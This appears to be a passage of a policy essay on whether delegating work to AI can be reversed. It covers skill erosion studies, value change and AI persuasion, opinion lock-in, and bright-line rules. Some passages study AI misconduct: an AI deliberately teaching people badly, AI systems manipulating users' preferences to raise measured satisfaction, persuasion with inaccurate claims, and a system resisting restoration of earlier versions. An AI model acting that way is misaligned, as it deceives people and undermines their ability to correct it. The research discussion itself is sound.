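Weapons laboratories have tried to preserve knowledge by recording it. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Los Alamos had started an archive because its scientists feared losing the ability to maintain the nuclear stockpile within 10 or 20 years. *You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes how the laboratory now also records its experts on video. Recordings can show how someone holds a tool, which a written report may leave out. But they can't correct a learner's mistakes, and an expert won't know to mention a detail whose importance nobody has noticed.

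Repeating the work avoids some of these problems. At the Ise shrine in Japan, carpenters put up new buildings on a neighbouring plot every 20 years, a custom that began in 690. A carpenter can help with one rebuilding at 25, lead the next at 45 and advise on a third at 65. With a 45-year interval, hardly anyone would do the job twice. The latest rebuilding, completed in 2013, cost around 55 billion yen, or nearly 3 billion yen per year of the cycle.

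Civil wars interrupted even this custom, and the inner shrine was not rebuilt between 1462 and 1585, a gap far longer than anyone's career. The carpenters who resumed the work could presumably draw on skills that temple builders elsewhere had kept, but nobody can be sure that they recovered the old method exactly. MacKenzie makes the same point about modern archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age tools, since we have only limited means of telling whether they work the way the original makers did.

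The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made the skill unnecessary. It brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011 and for students at the Naval Academy in 2015, because an enemy might jam or disable the satellites. Recovering the skill took little effort because many serving officers had learned it before 2006, the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and the government still published the yearly tables of star positions that navigators need. But the new Naval Academy course took only a few hours, which is enough to teach the principle but probably not to make anyone reliable in bad weather.

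AI systems could help preserve skills. MacKenzie described tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to putting human knowledge into machines, but systems that learn from examples don't need anyone to spell out the rules. An AI system that had run a factory for 40 years might be able to teach people to run it, which would make recovery much faster than it was for Fogbank. But people would then be relying on the system they wanted to replace. If it taught them badly, whether through error or by design, they might not find out until they had switched it off, unless they had kept some experienced workers who could check the lessons.

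## Does using AI erode human skill?

Factories and shipyards lost skills after they stopped production. People who use AI usually keep working, but they may get less practice at the tasks AI does for them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how this affects people's ability to work without AI.

### Experienced doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics used the software only on some days, which allowed a comparison of unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced and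 the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The odds of finding one fell by 31 percent after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics filled the time with patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as we would expect if some of those high rates had been luck. Even with the software, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients,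 fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, or busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after AI software is taken away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres wide. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and fell back to 36.3 percent without it. Neither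 group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

This is better evidence about withdrawal than the Polish study, but it doesn't prove that skill survives. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and about 17 months passed on average between their first and last phases. Without a comparison group of trainees who never had the software, we can't tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

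A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors kept up their unaided detection rates after the software arrived. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a "reassuring signal", though Pedersen and colleagues point out that experience gained over three years could hide a loss of skill.

Pilots have long worked with automation. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots in automated cockpits lose the skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigating and recalling procedures. According to *The enrichment paradox*, pilots kept their hand-flying skills well, but 38 percent failed basic tests of whether they understood the aircraft's situation. Testing only their hand-flying would therefore have missed the main loss of skill.

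### Learners who never acquire the skill

Experienced doctors can get out of practice, but people who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks using a programming library new to them. They gave half an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, then tested everyone without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the test and the other group 67 percent. The difference is fairly large, about three quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

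The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one, so they had less practice at fixing them. This is a problem for anyone who expects people to supervise AI-written code, because supervisors need debugging skills.

How the developers used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the test, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. But the developers chose their own methods, and the groups were tiny. The trial lasted about an hour, and most participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so they were new only to this library. The trial doesn't show what happens to someone who learns to program with AI from the start.

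*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials, some of which found that AI improved skills and others that it harmed them. In one, Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with mathematics on about 1,000 secondary school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did even better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students without AI.

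*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the clearest positive result. The study gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and allowed some to use AI. Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better unaided essays in the second session. The advantage lasted for students who had used AI to explain things, but not for those who had it write for them.

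Both groups in that experiment spent about the same time studying, but outside a laboratory, students can also use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform whose owner employs some of the researchers. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that students have to work on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems.

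In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, though this estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 percent. A 25 percent fall in the odds would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60 percent to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, where students could use AI, the odds rose by 85 percent. The study has no direct data on AI use, but worse teaching or weaker students would be hard to reconcile with results that moved in opposite directions. AI can apparently make an hour of study more productive and still leave students knowing less, because they study for fewer hours.

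### Why never learning is harder to reverse

Experienced members of a profession who lose some of their skill can practise again and help one another, but newer members who never learned it need full training, which only people with the skill can give. Fan calls education society's main way of recovering from technological change, because the next generation has always been able to learn what the new economy needed. That recovery depends on the next generation still being able to learn.

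There are early hints that AI affects the skills of senior and junior professionals differently. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A profession's senior members could therefore improve while their successors fall behind.

Employers could easily confuse skill lost through lack of practice with skill that was never learned. Suppose that everyone who trained before AI scores 80 on an unaided test, and everyone who trained with it scores 50. If careers last 40 years and people enter at a steady rate, the profession's average falls to 72.5 after ten years. The average would also be 72.5 if everyone had trained before AI and then lost 7.5 points through lack of practice. A short refresher course might be enough to restore the lost skill, but the quarter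 of the profession that never learned it would need full training.

Counting practitioners wouldn't reveal a loss of skill, because newcomers who can work only with AI would still fill every post. An inspector would have to test people without AI and group the results by the year each person trained.

### Does the skill come back?

Some of the drop in performance that researchers measure just after people lose access to AI is probably not lost skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults. In one, participants solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. They then solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for people who had never had the assistant. People don't forget fractions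 in fifteen minutes, so the participants may instead have become less willing to work. Those who had asked the assistant for answers also skipped more problems afterwards.

Even this short-term drop doesn't always appear. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm when participants answered follow-up questions immediately after losing their assistant, but those questions were about the task they had just done rather than a new one.

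A four-week study of how well people spot misinformation comes closest to measuring recovery. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that unaided accuracy fell within each session after people had used AI, then partly recovered before the next. This fits tiredness or short-term dependence better than lasting loss. By contrast, Fan describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower. Rest won't close that kind of gap, because the students have to learn what they missed.

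None of these studies measured how long people who had lost a professional skill needed to regain it through retraining. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline might disappear after they stopped using the software, but the doctors in their own study had not declined, so they couldn't observe a recovery. *The enrichment paradox* estimates how fast people lose skills in education, colonoscopy and aviation, but it fits each rate to a single measured decline, which provides no evidence about how fast they regain them.

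### Are employers still training beginners?

Professions also need employers who will hire people before they are fully useful. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software. New graduates used to start with routine coding and bug fixes, the tasks AI does most easily. If firms hire fewer graduates, and the ones they hire learn less because they use AI, the supply of senior developers will eventually fall, even though firms would still need them to check the AI's work.

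Fan cites studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

A competing explanation is remote work. Computer-based jobs are exposed to AI, but people can also do them from home, where beginners get less help from colleagues. Managers who can't easily train beginners remotely may prefer to hire experienced staff. To separate the explanations, researchers could compare jobs equally suited to remote work that differ in how much of the work AI can do. If young people's employment fell equally in the jobs more and less exposed to AI, AI would probably not be the cause.

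The remedy depends on why firms stopped hiring beginners. If the reason was remote work, limiting AI would do little to help them. The effect on the supply of teachers is the same whatever the reason beginners went untrained.

A 19 percent fall is also far from a collapse. If a craft that normally takes in 100 people a year took in 81, and each worked for 40 years, it would eventually have 3,240 members instead of 4,000. That is still plenty of teachers, provided the 81 learn to do the work themselves, which hiring figures don't measure.

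### What would show irreversible erosion?

To show that a profession had irreversibly lost a skill, researchers would first need to test a representative sample of its members over several years, without AI during the tests, and find a decline that similar people with less access to AI did not share. Then they would need to take AI away from some members, offer them retraining, and find that too few regained the old standard within the time and cost that a law allowed. They would also need to check that retired members, related trades and good records couldn't make up for the loss.

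Current findings fall well short of this. The two main colonoscopy studies covered 19 and 13 doctors, the programming trial lasted an hour, and the mathematics records concern students rather than a profession. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support claims about whole populations in either direction, because the trials that measure unaided ability are small and most large records of AI use don't measure it. The evidence gives good reason to think people often learn less when AI does the work for them, but nobody has tested across a profession whether they could catch up later.

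Such a test would also be slow. If a law allowed five years for recovery, researchers could not show that a profession had failed to recover until five years after they took AI away. In a profession with 40-year careers, about an eighth of the members who trained before AI would retire during those five years.

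## Would people whose values had been changed want to change them back?

Researchers would test whether people can recover a skill by taking AI away and offering retraining, which works only if people want the skill back. Changing people's values can remove their wish to go back while leaving the means intact, and asking the four questions about reversibility doesn't reveal this.

Suppose a country hands its parliament to AI systems on condition that voters can restore elections by referendum at any time. Thirty years later, 90 percent of voters prefer the AI parliament and nobody has called a referendum. The voters may have learned that AI systems govern well, or living under AI systems may have changed what they want from a government. A referendum would give the same result either way.

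### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If justice means giving people what they want, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. The fox doesn't know it is happening, unlike a Buddhist who deliberately trains himself to want less.

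Voters who have had no say for thirty years may decide that politics was tedious, but their contentment would be weak evidence that they had lost nothing. Yet some adapted preferences seem sensible. A violinist who injures her hand may come to love teaching and stand by that preference when she thinks it over. Some philosophers therefore judge an adapted preference by whether the person endorses it on reflection. Others object only to influences that people don't know about. This suggests checking a view by telling people how they came to hold it and seeing whether they keep it.

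People who stopped wanting something because they couldn't have it may also want it again once they can. A country could hold a real election every ten years even if no one asked for one, much as a firm might have its clerks do the accounts by hand to stay in practice.

L. A. Paul described a harder case in *Transformative Experience* (2014), in which you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so love it and would never go back. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and becoming one would change what you care about. Your friends' enthusiasm shows that vampires like being vampires, but not that you should become one. Paul thought that choosing to have a first child has the same structure. Her argument also counts against refusing, because people who stay human don't know what they are turning down.

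### Which preferences should count?

Most methods for training AI systems to do what people want assume that those wants stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person has a "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and anything else that affects the person's judgements. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, or way of scoring events, and an AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

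Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose that each version of Bob would score every showing the same way, and that showing him nothing scores 0. The total then depends on whose scores count:

| Showings | Bob's preferences before | Preferences he has each time | Preferences afterwards |
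|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

Judged by the preferences Bob has at each moment, converting him is worthwhile from the third showing on, and the total keeps rising for as long as he stays converted. This standard therefore favours lasting changes over temporary ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. An AI system that maximises moment-to-moment satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will make the change if the average score afterwards would be higher than the best achievable without it. For example, if someone scores 5 a day now and would score 6 a day after a change that itself lowers the total by 300, a system that plans over more than 300 days will make the change.

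Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead will offer clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later disappointment.

Counting only a person's initial preferences also causes problems. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep him one and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him while he was miserable.

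They compare eight standards and find a flaw in each. One that they propose themselves, unambiguous desirability, allows a policy $\pi$ only if every cognitive state $\theta$ the person could reach scores it at least as high as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total score under $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Teaching Bob to cook might pass if both versions of him liked it, but converting him fails because his original self objects. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many situations only doing nothing would pass.

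The standard would also protect changes that had already happened. In the paper's example, Bob returns to his old views when the system leaves him alone. If he kept his new views instead, a system that talked him out of the conspiracy theories would fail the test, because the converted Bob would object. A moratorium that gave every possible version of a population a veto would make it hard to modify people's values, and just as hard to undo a modification that had happened anyway.

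No formula can determine which Bob is right. The same numbers would fit a teenager who hates practising the piano, does it because her parents insist, and grows up to love it.

### How well can AI change minds?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further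 than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed a position beforehand, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders.

AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. This weakens the case for checking a changed view by telling people where it came from, since someone who has read 37 claims in 15 minutes may not know which one changed her mind.

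In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated the issues again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI had persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than canvassers had. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

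That is fairly reassuring about single conversations, because most people returned to roughly their earlier opinions without any help. But two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the remaining effect will last. The 1.9 points will fall to about 0.3 after another ten months if the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, but they may stay if it shrank quickly and then levelled off. In that case, ten conversations about the same issue could leave a lasting shift of up to 19 points, if their effects added up. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated conversations, although hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Their study also measured opinions on policy, which people probably give up more easily than their concern for self-government.

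### Opinions that go round in a loop

Chatbots also learn from the people they influence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that language models pick up people's beliefs from data, repeat them to people with added confidence, and then learn the more confident beliefs from the next round of data. In their mathematical model, one AI system and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each round, every user receives fresh but imperfect evidence. The AI system combines the users' beliefs, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and each user gives the system's answer a weight $\lambda_2$. Users treat the answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice, and the system learns the inflated confidence from them. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

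$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues add that larger groups won't necessarily cross it more easily, because people may give less weight to each source as groups grow.

The paper that presents this model calls the lock-in irreversible, but that depends on the trust weights staying the same. If users later trusted the system enough less to bring the left-hand side of the lock-in condition below 1, the model's equations imply that the old belief would lose influence every round while fresh evidence built up, and the group would eventually find the truth. Users could therefore escape the lock-in at any time by becoming sceptical enough, but they probably wouldn't, because they are confident in a belief that a trusted source keeps confirming.

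Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was what they had told it. On all four topics, their opinions gathered near one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence, so it is unclear how well their agreement would have held up if they had.

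Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six estimates were negative but only two were statistically significant. They describe this as early-stage evidence, since something else may have changed at the same time as the models. What people type to a chatbot may also differ from what they believe, and the data can't show whether users' ideas became more varied again after they stopped using it.

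### AI systems that never change their minds

The main worry about AI systems' own values is that nobody could change them. In a 2022 paper on lock-in, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can, would make it possible to keep a set of goals stable for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions depart from their founders' goals because the founders die, their successors reinterpret the rules, and rivals overthrow them. An institution run by AI systems could keep a system that understood the founders' wishes in detail and consult it about every new case. It could store identical copies of that system in many places and repair any that changed. If the institution also had more economic and military power than anyone else, no rival could overthrow it.

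Storing values is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its goals, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption every year, and restores all five to the majority version once a year. It would lose the original only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year, which would happen about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, it would happen about once in two billion years. By comparison, if each human generation kept 99 percent of its parents' commitment to a value, about two thirds would remain after 1,000 years and 2 percent after 10,000.

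Extra copies don't help preserve a lock-in if all the systems change their minds for the same reason. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on the stakes of lock-in, argues that any locked-in state has some small chance $k$ of ending each year, so it lasts about $1/k$ years on average. For example, an AI system might abandon the state if it had valued that state only as a means to something else. The yearly chance of ending is a good reason to doubt that a lock-in would last trillions of years, but it matters much less for a moratorium. If $k$ is one in a million, the chance that the lock-in ends within 50 years is 0.005 percent.

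Exact copying can also make AI values easier to restore than human ones. If engineers have kept an earlier version of a system and still control the computers, they can reinstall it and recover all its old values, which nobody can do with a human population. Much therefore depends on who holds the earlier versions and whether the current system would let them use one.

Fixing an AI system's goal can also leave people's values open to change. Suppose the system's only permanent goal is to give people what they want. If it can influence them, changing their wants may be easier than satisfying them.

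### Don't values drift anyway?

Nobody chose to have farming replace hunting and gathering ten thousand years ago, or chose the values that came with it. Hanson, the economist who criticised the long reflection, thinks people who fear AI's values often overlook this. His *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As he paraphrases them, knowing that a mind evolved or learned from data is little help in predicting what it will want in new conditions. His title points to a difficulty with this argument, which is that human descendants also live in new conditions.

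Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* reports an exchange in which Hanson asks a woman named Katja which change in values worries her. She suggests AI systems that want only profit, and he replies that people already want profit. She also says she wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods, but wouldn't want to stop caring whether she enjoyed her food.

*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* answers that earlier people didn't endorse the drift either, and that AI makes all change much faster. The first point is right, since a loss that happens in every generation can still be a loss. Hanson himself doesn't treat drift as harmless. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that changes in values usually end a fight, after which the winners tell stories about why everyone should be happy with the result, and he asks how far we can trust them. This is a reason to discount the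 approval of people whose values have already changed, including voters who have grown used to an AI parliament.

In the past, values drifted in different directions in different places, so people who disliked their own society's direction could see alternatives. A few AI systems that talked to billions of people could push them all the same way within a decade. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the cultural routes to gradual disempowerment. But Hanson is right that today's values can't be the standard, because they would change without AI too. A fairer standard is the values people would have reached without the influence, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural evolution of a person's preferences. Nobody can observe this for a whole society, though a group that the influence hasn't reached may show roughly what it would have been.

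### A test for suspect changes

One possible criterion is that a change in values is suspect if the people who held the earlier values would reject it and an unaffected group would reject it too. The first condition excludes changes that people wanted. The second excludes changes that would probably have happened anyway, since the unaffected group goes on drifting at the ordinary pace. Four invented cases show how it works:

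| Change | People beforehand | Unaffected group | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots convert a town to a conspiracy theory | reject | reject | yes |
| A country comes to accept votes for women, as its neighbours have | reject | accept | no |
| People welcome AI companions, then lose interest in friends | accept | reject | no |
| A region turns against slavery, and only slaveholders are consulted | reject | reject | yes |

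The first two results look right. The third goes wrong because people accepted the companions without foreseeing the effect. If they had been asked beforehand whether they wanted to lose interest in their friends, they would have said no, and the change would count as suspect. The question therefore has to describe the result as well as the product. The fourth goes wrong because the enslaved people weren't asked. If they had been, most of those asked might well have welcomed the change.

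Paul's argument points to a weakness in the test that better questions can't fix. Neither group has lived with the new values, so both may reject something that people can appreciate only from the inside. A young man who leaves a strict village for the city and loses his faith would fail the test, because his former self and his neighbours would both disapprove. Yet he chose to move, and he can go home whenever he likes. Failing the test should therefore lead to a review of how the change came about, but shouldn't count as proof of harm.

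The test also needs a group that AI hasn't affected, and there may soon be none. Communities that refuse AI for religious reasons would be a poor comparison, because they already differed from everyone else. A government could instead introduce an AI system region by region, in random order, over several years. The later regions would miss some benefits, and people in different regions would still talk to one another, so the system could influence regions that didn't have it yet.

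Suppose the review finds that an AI system did change a region's values in a way that both groups reject, and that the people there are now happy with their new values. Changing them back would be another value modification. The people in the region would reject it but the unaffected group would approve, so the criterion wouldn't count it as suspect. The criterion would also let a majority "cure" converts to a new religion. Drafters could use it to decide whether to permit an influence, or to stop one still under way, but using it to justify reversing one would be dangerous. The reviewers could tell the people in the region what had happened to them, give them access to other opinions and hold the election that nobody had asked for. If they still preferred their new values, nobody could restore the old ones without doing to them what the AI system had done.

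## Can a bright-line rule stop a gradual slide?

Nobody can fairly reverse a change in values once people are happy with it, so legislators would have to stop it while it was under way. Lost skills and delegated work also become harder to recover the longer people wait. But these changes can happen in hundreds of small steps, and a legislator may find nothing worth forbidding in any single one. The usual remedy is a bright-line rule, whose breach anyone can recognise without weighing the circumstances. Philosophers have studied a simple case in which someone badly needs such a rule but has trouble justifying one.

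### The man who always takes the money

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he seems to gain $10,000 and lose nothing. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to return to 0. He knows this from the start, because he may try any setting before he chooses.

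A natural reply is that the self-torturer has added up wrongly. If $10 million isn't worth the pain at the end, the pain added by the average step outweighs the $10,000 he gets for it, so some steps must make him worse off even though he can't feel the difference. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer this in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny chance of causing cancer. Every decision to smoke is then the same as the last, so a smoker who weighs each one separately should smoke either always or never. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems reasonable.

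Quinn's answer was that the man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance, such as 300, and keep to it. But at 300 he still prefers 301 and has learned nothing new. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that he should stop anyway, because if he breaks this plan he has little reason to think he will keep another. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that someone who planned to stop at 25 could stop at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable increase in pain. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that a man who never made a plan can go all the way to 1,000 without breaking one, although he has clearly gone wrong.

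Tenenbaum and Raffman think the man has a vague goal, a life fairly free of pain. Writing a book is a similar goal, because no particular afternoon's work is necessary, but an author who never works won't finish. The man's goal allows him to stop at any of many settings, but it requires him to stop at one of them. If he never stops, his choices are irrational as a whole, even though no single choice is.

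This is plausible for a person but awkward for a law, because an inspector would never find a step to forbid. White objects that it also gives the self-torturer no way to decide what to do in any given week. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the reasoning fails for most vague projects, including his.

White proposes that the man compare each new setting with where he began, rather than with the setting he is on. He should advance only if the step could have belonged to a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one. To find the limit, White borrows a method from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The man considers only settings far enough apart that he can feel the difference, such as 0, 50 and 100. If he prefers 300 to every earlier one, but prefers some earlier one to 350, he should stop at 300.

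The choice of comparison matters for delegation too. Suppose a ministry would need one year to take its work back from AI systems, and each month it delegates more, adding 2 percent to that time. A rule against any step that adds more than 5 percent would never stop it, and after 100 months the ministry would need more than seven years. A rule that the time may never exceed two years would stop it after 35 months. Unlike the self-torturer, the ministry's officials can measure a loss they don't notice.

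### Rules before the act, standards after it

The two-year limit is a rule, whereas a law against "excessive" delegation would be a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers decide what a rule means before people act, while a court decides what a standard means afterwards. Rules cost more to write and standards cost more each time somebody applies them, so a rule is usually the better choice for acts that happen often. If a rule costs €2 million to write and €100 per case to apply, and judging a case under a standard costs €10,000, the rule is cheaper after about 200 cases.

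A country would hand over its army only once, unlike bookkeeping, which thousands of firms delegate, so on cost alone a standard would suit the army better than a rule. But a court that reviews an irreversible step afterwards can only find that it shouldn't have happened. A standard would work here only if somebody, such as a licensing authority, applied it to each proposal in advance.

Kaplow also discusses how rules cover too much and too little. The ministry's two-year limit might forbid a harmless delegation of parking permits and allow a dangerous delegation of police records that officials could reverse in 20 months. Lawmakers can reduce these errors by adding detail, since how precise a law is doesn't depend on when it gets its content (Kaplow 2012, *General Characteristics of Rules*). But a bright line is useful mainly because it leaves little room for argument, and every exception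 adds some.

### Why people respect arbitrary lines

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected the stranger to think of it too, even though it isn't an especially good place to meet.

Schelling thought that limits in war work the same way. Enemies who can't negotiate can still both observe "no gas", because any use of gas is unmistakable, whereas "some gas" would leave them to guess how much, where and against whom. Similarly, an army may stop at a river because there is no obvious next place to stop once it has crossed. People can always defend a conspicuous line by pointing out that there is no obvious alternative.

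A line has to be a place where people expect one another to stop, so that crossing it shows that someone is no longer observing a limit. It doesn't have to fall where the harm begins. For the self-torturer, only the zero setting is such a place, and stopping there would mean refusing money he could safely have taken.

### How one step makes the next likelier

Unlike Quinn's man, who makes all the decisions himself, a society makes decisions through voters who disagree. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Volokh (2003) shows how this disagreement can lead a country, step by step, to a policy that most of its voters would have rejected if it had been proposed directly.

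Suppose a city considers street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want none, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. In each of the last two groups, three in ten think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 percent of the vote and fail. Plain cameras would get 56 percent and pass. Once the city has paid for them, the cost no longer deters anyone, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring in the kind they opposed, although nobody's opinions changed.

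A first step can also change the makeup of the electorate that votes on the second. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own handguns. A ban is supported by 20 percent of owners and 75 percent of everyone else, or 47.5 percent overall. A costly training requirement then reduces owners to 40 percent of voters. Support within each group stays the same, but overall support for the ban rises to 53 percent. Replacing bookkeepers with AI could have a similar effect, because it would leave fewer voters whose living depended on keeping people in the job.

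Volokh also expects voters, legislators and journalists to pay little attention to small changes, and even less to the sixth or seventh in a series. People who object to every one look like extremists. Once a law exists, some voters who disliked it will support harsher enforcement because they dislike seeing people ignore it.

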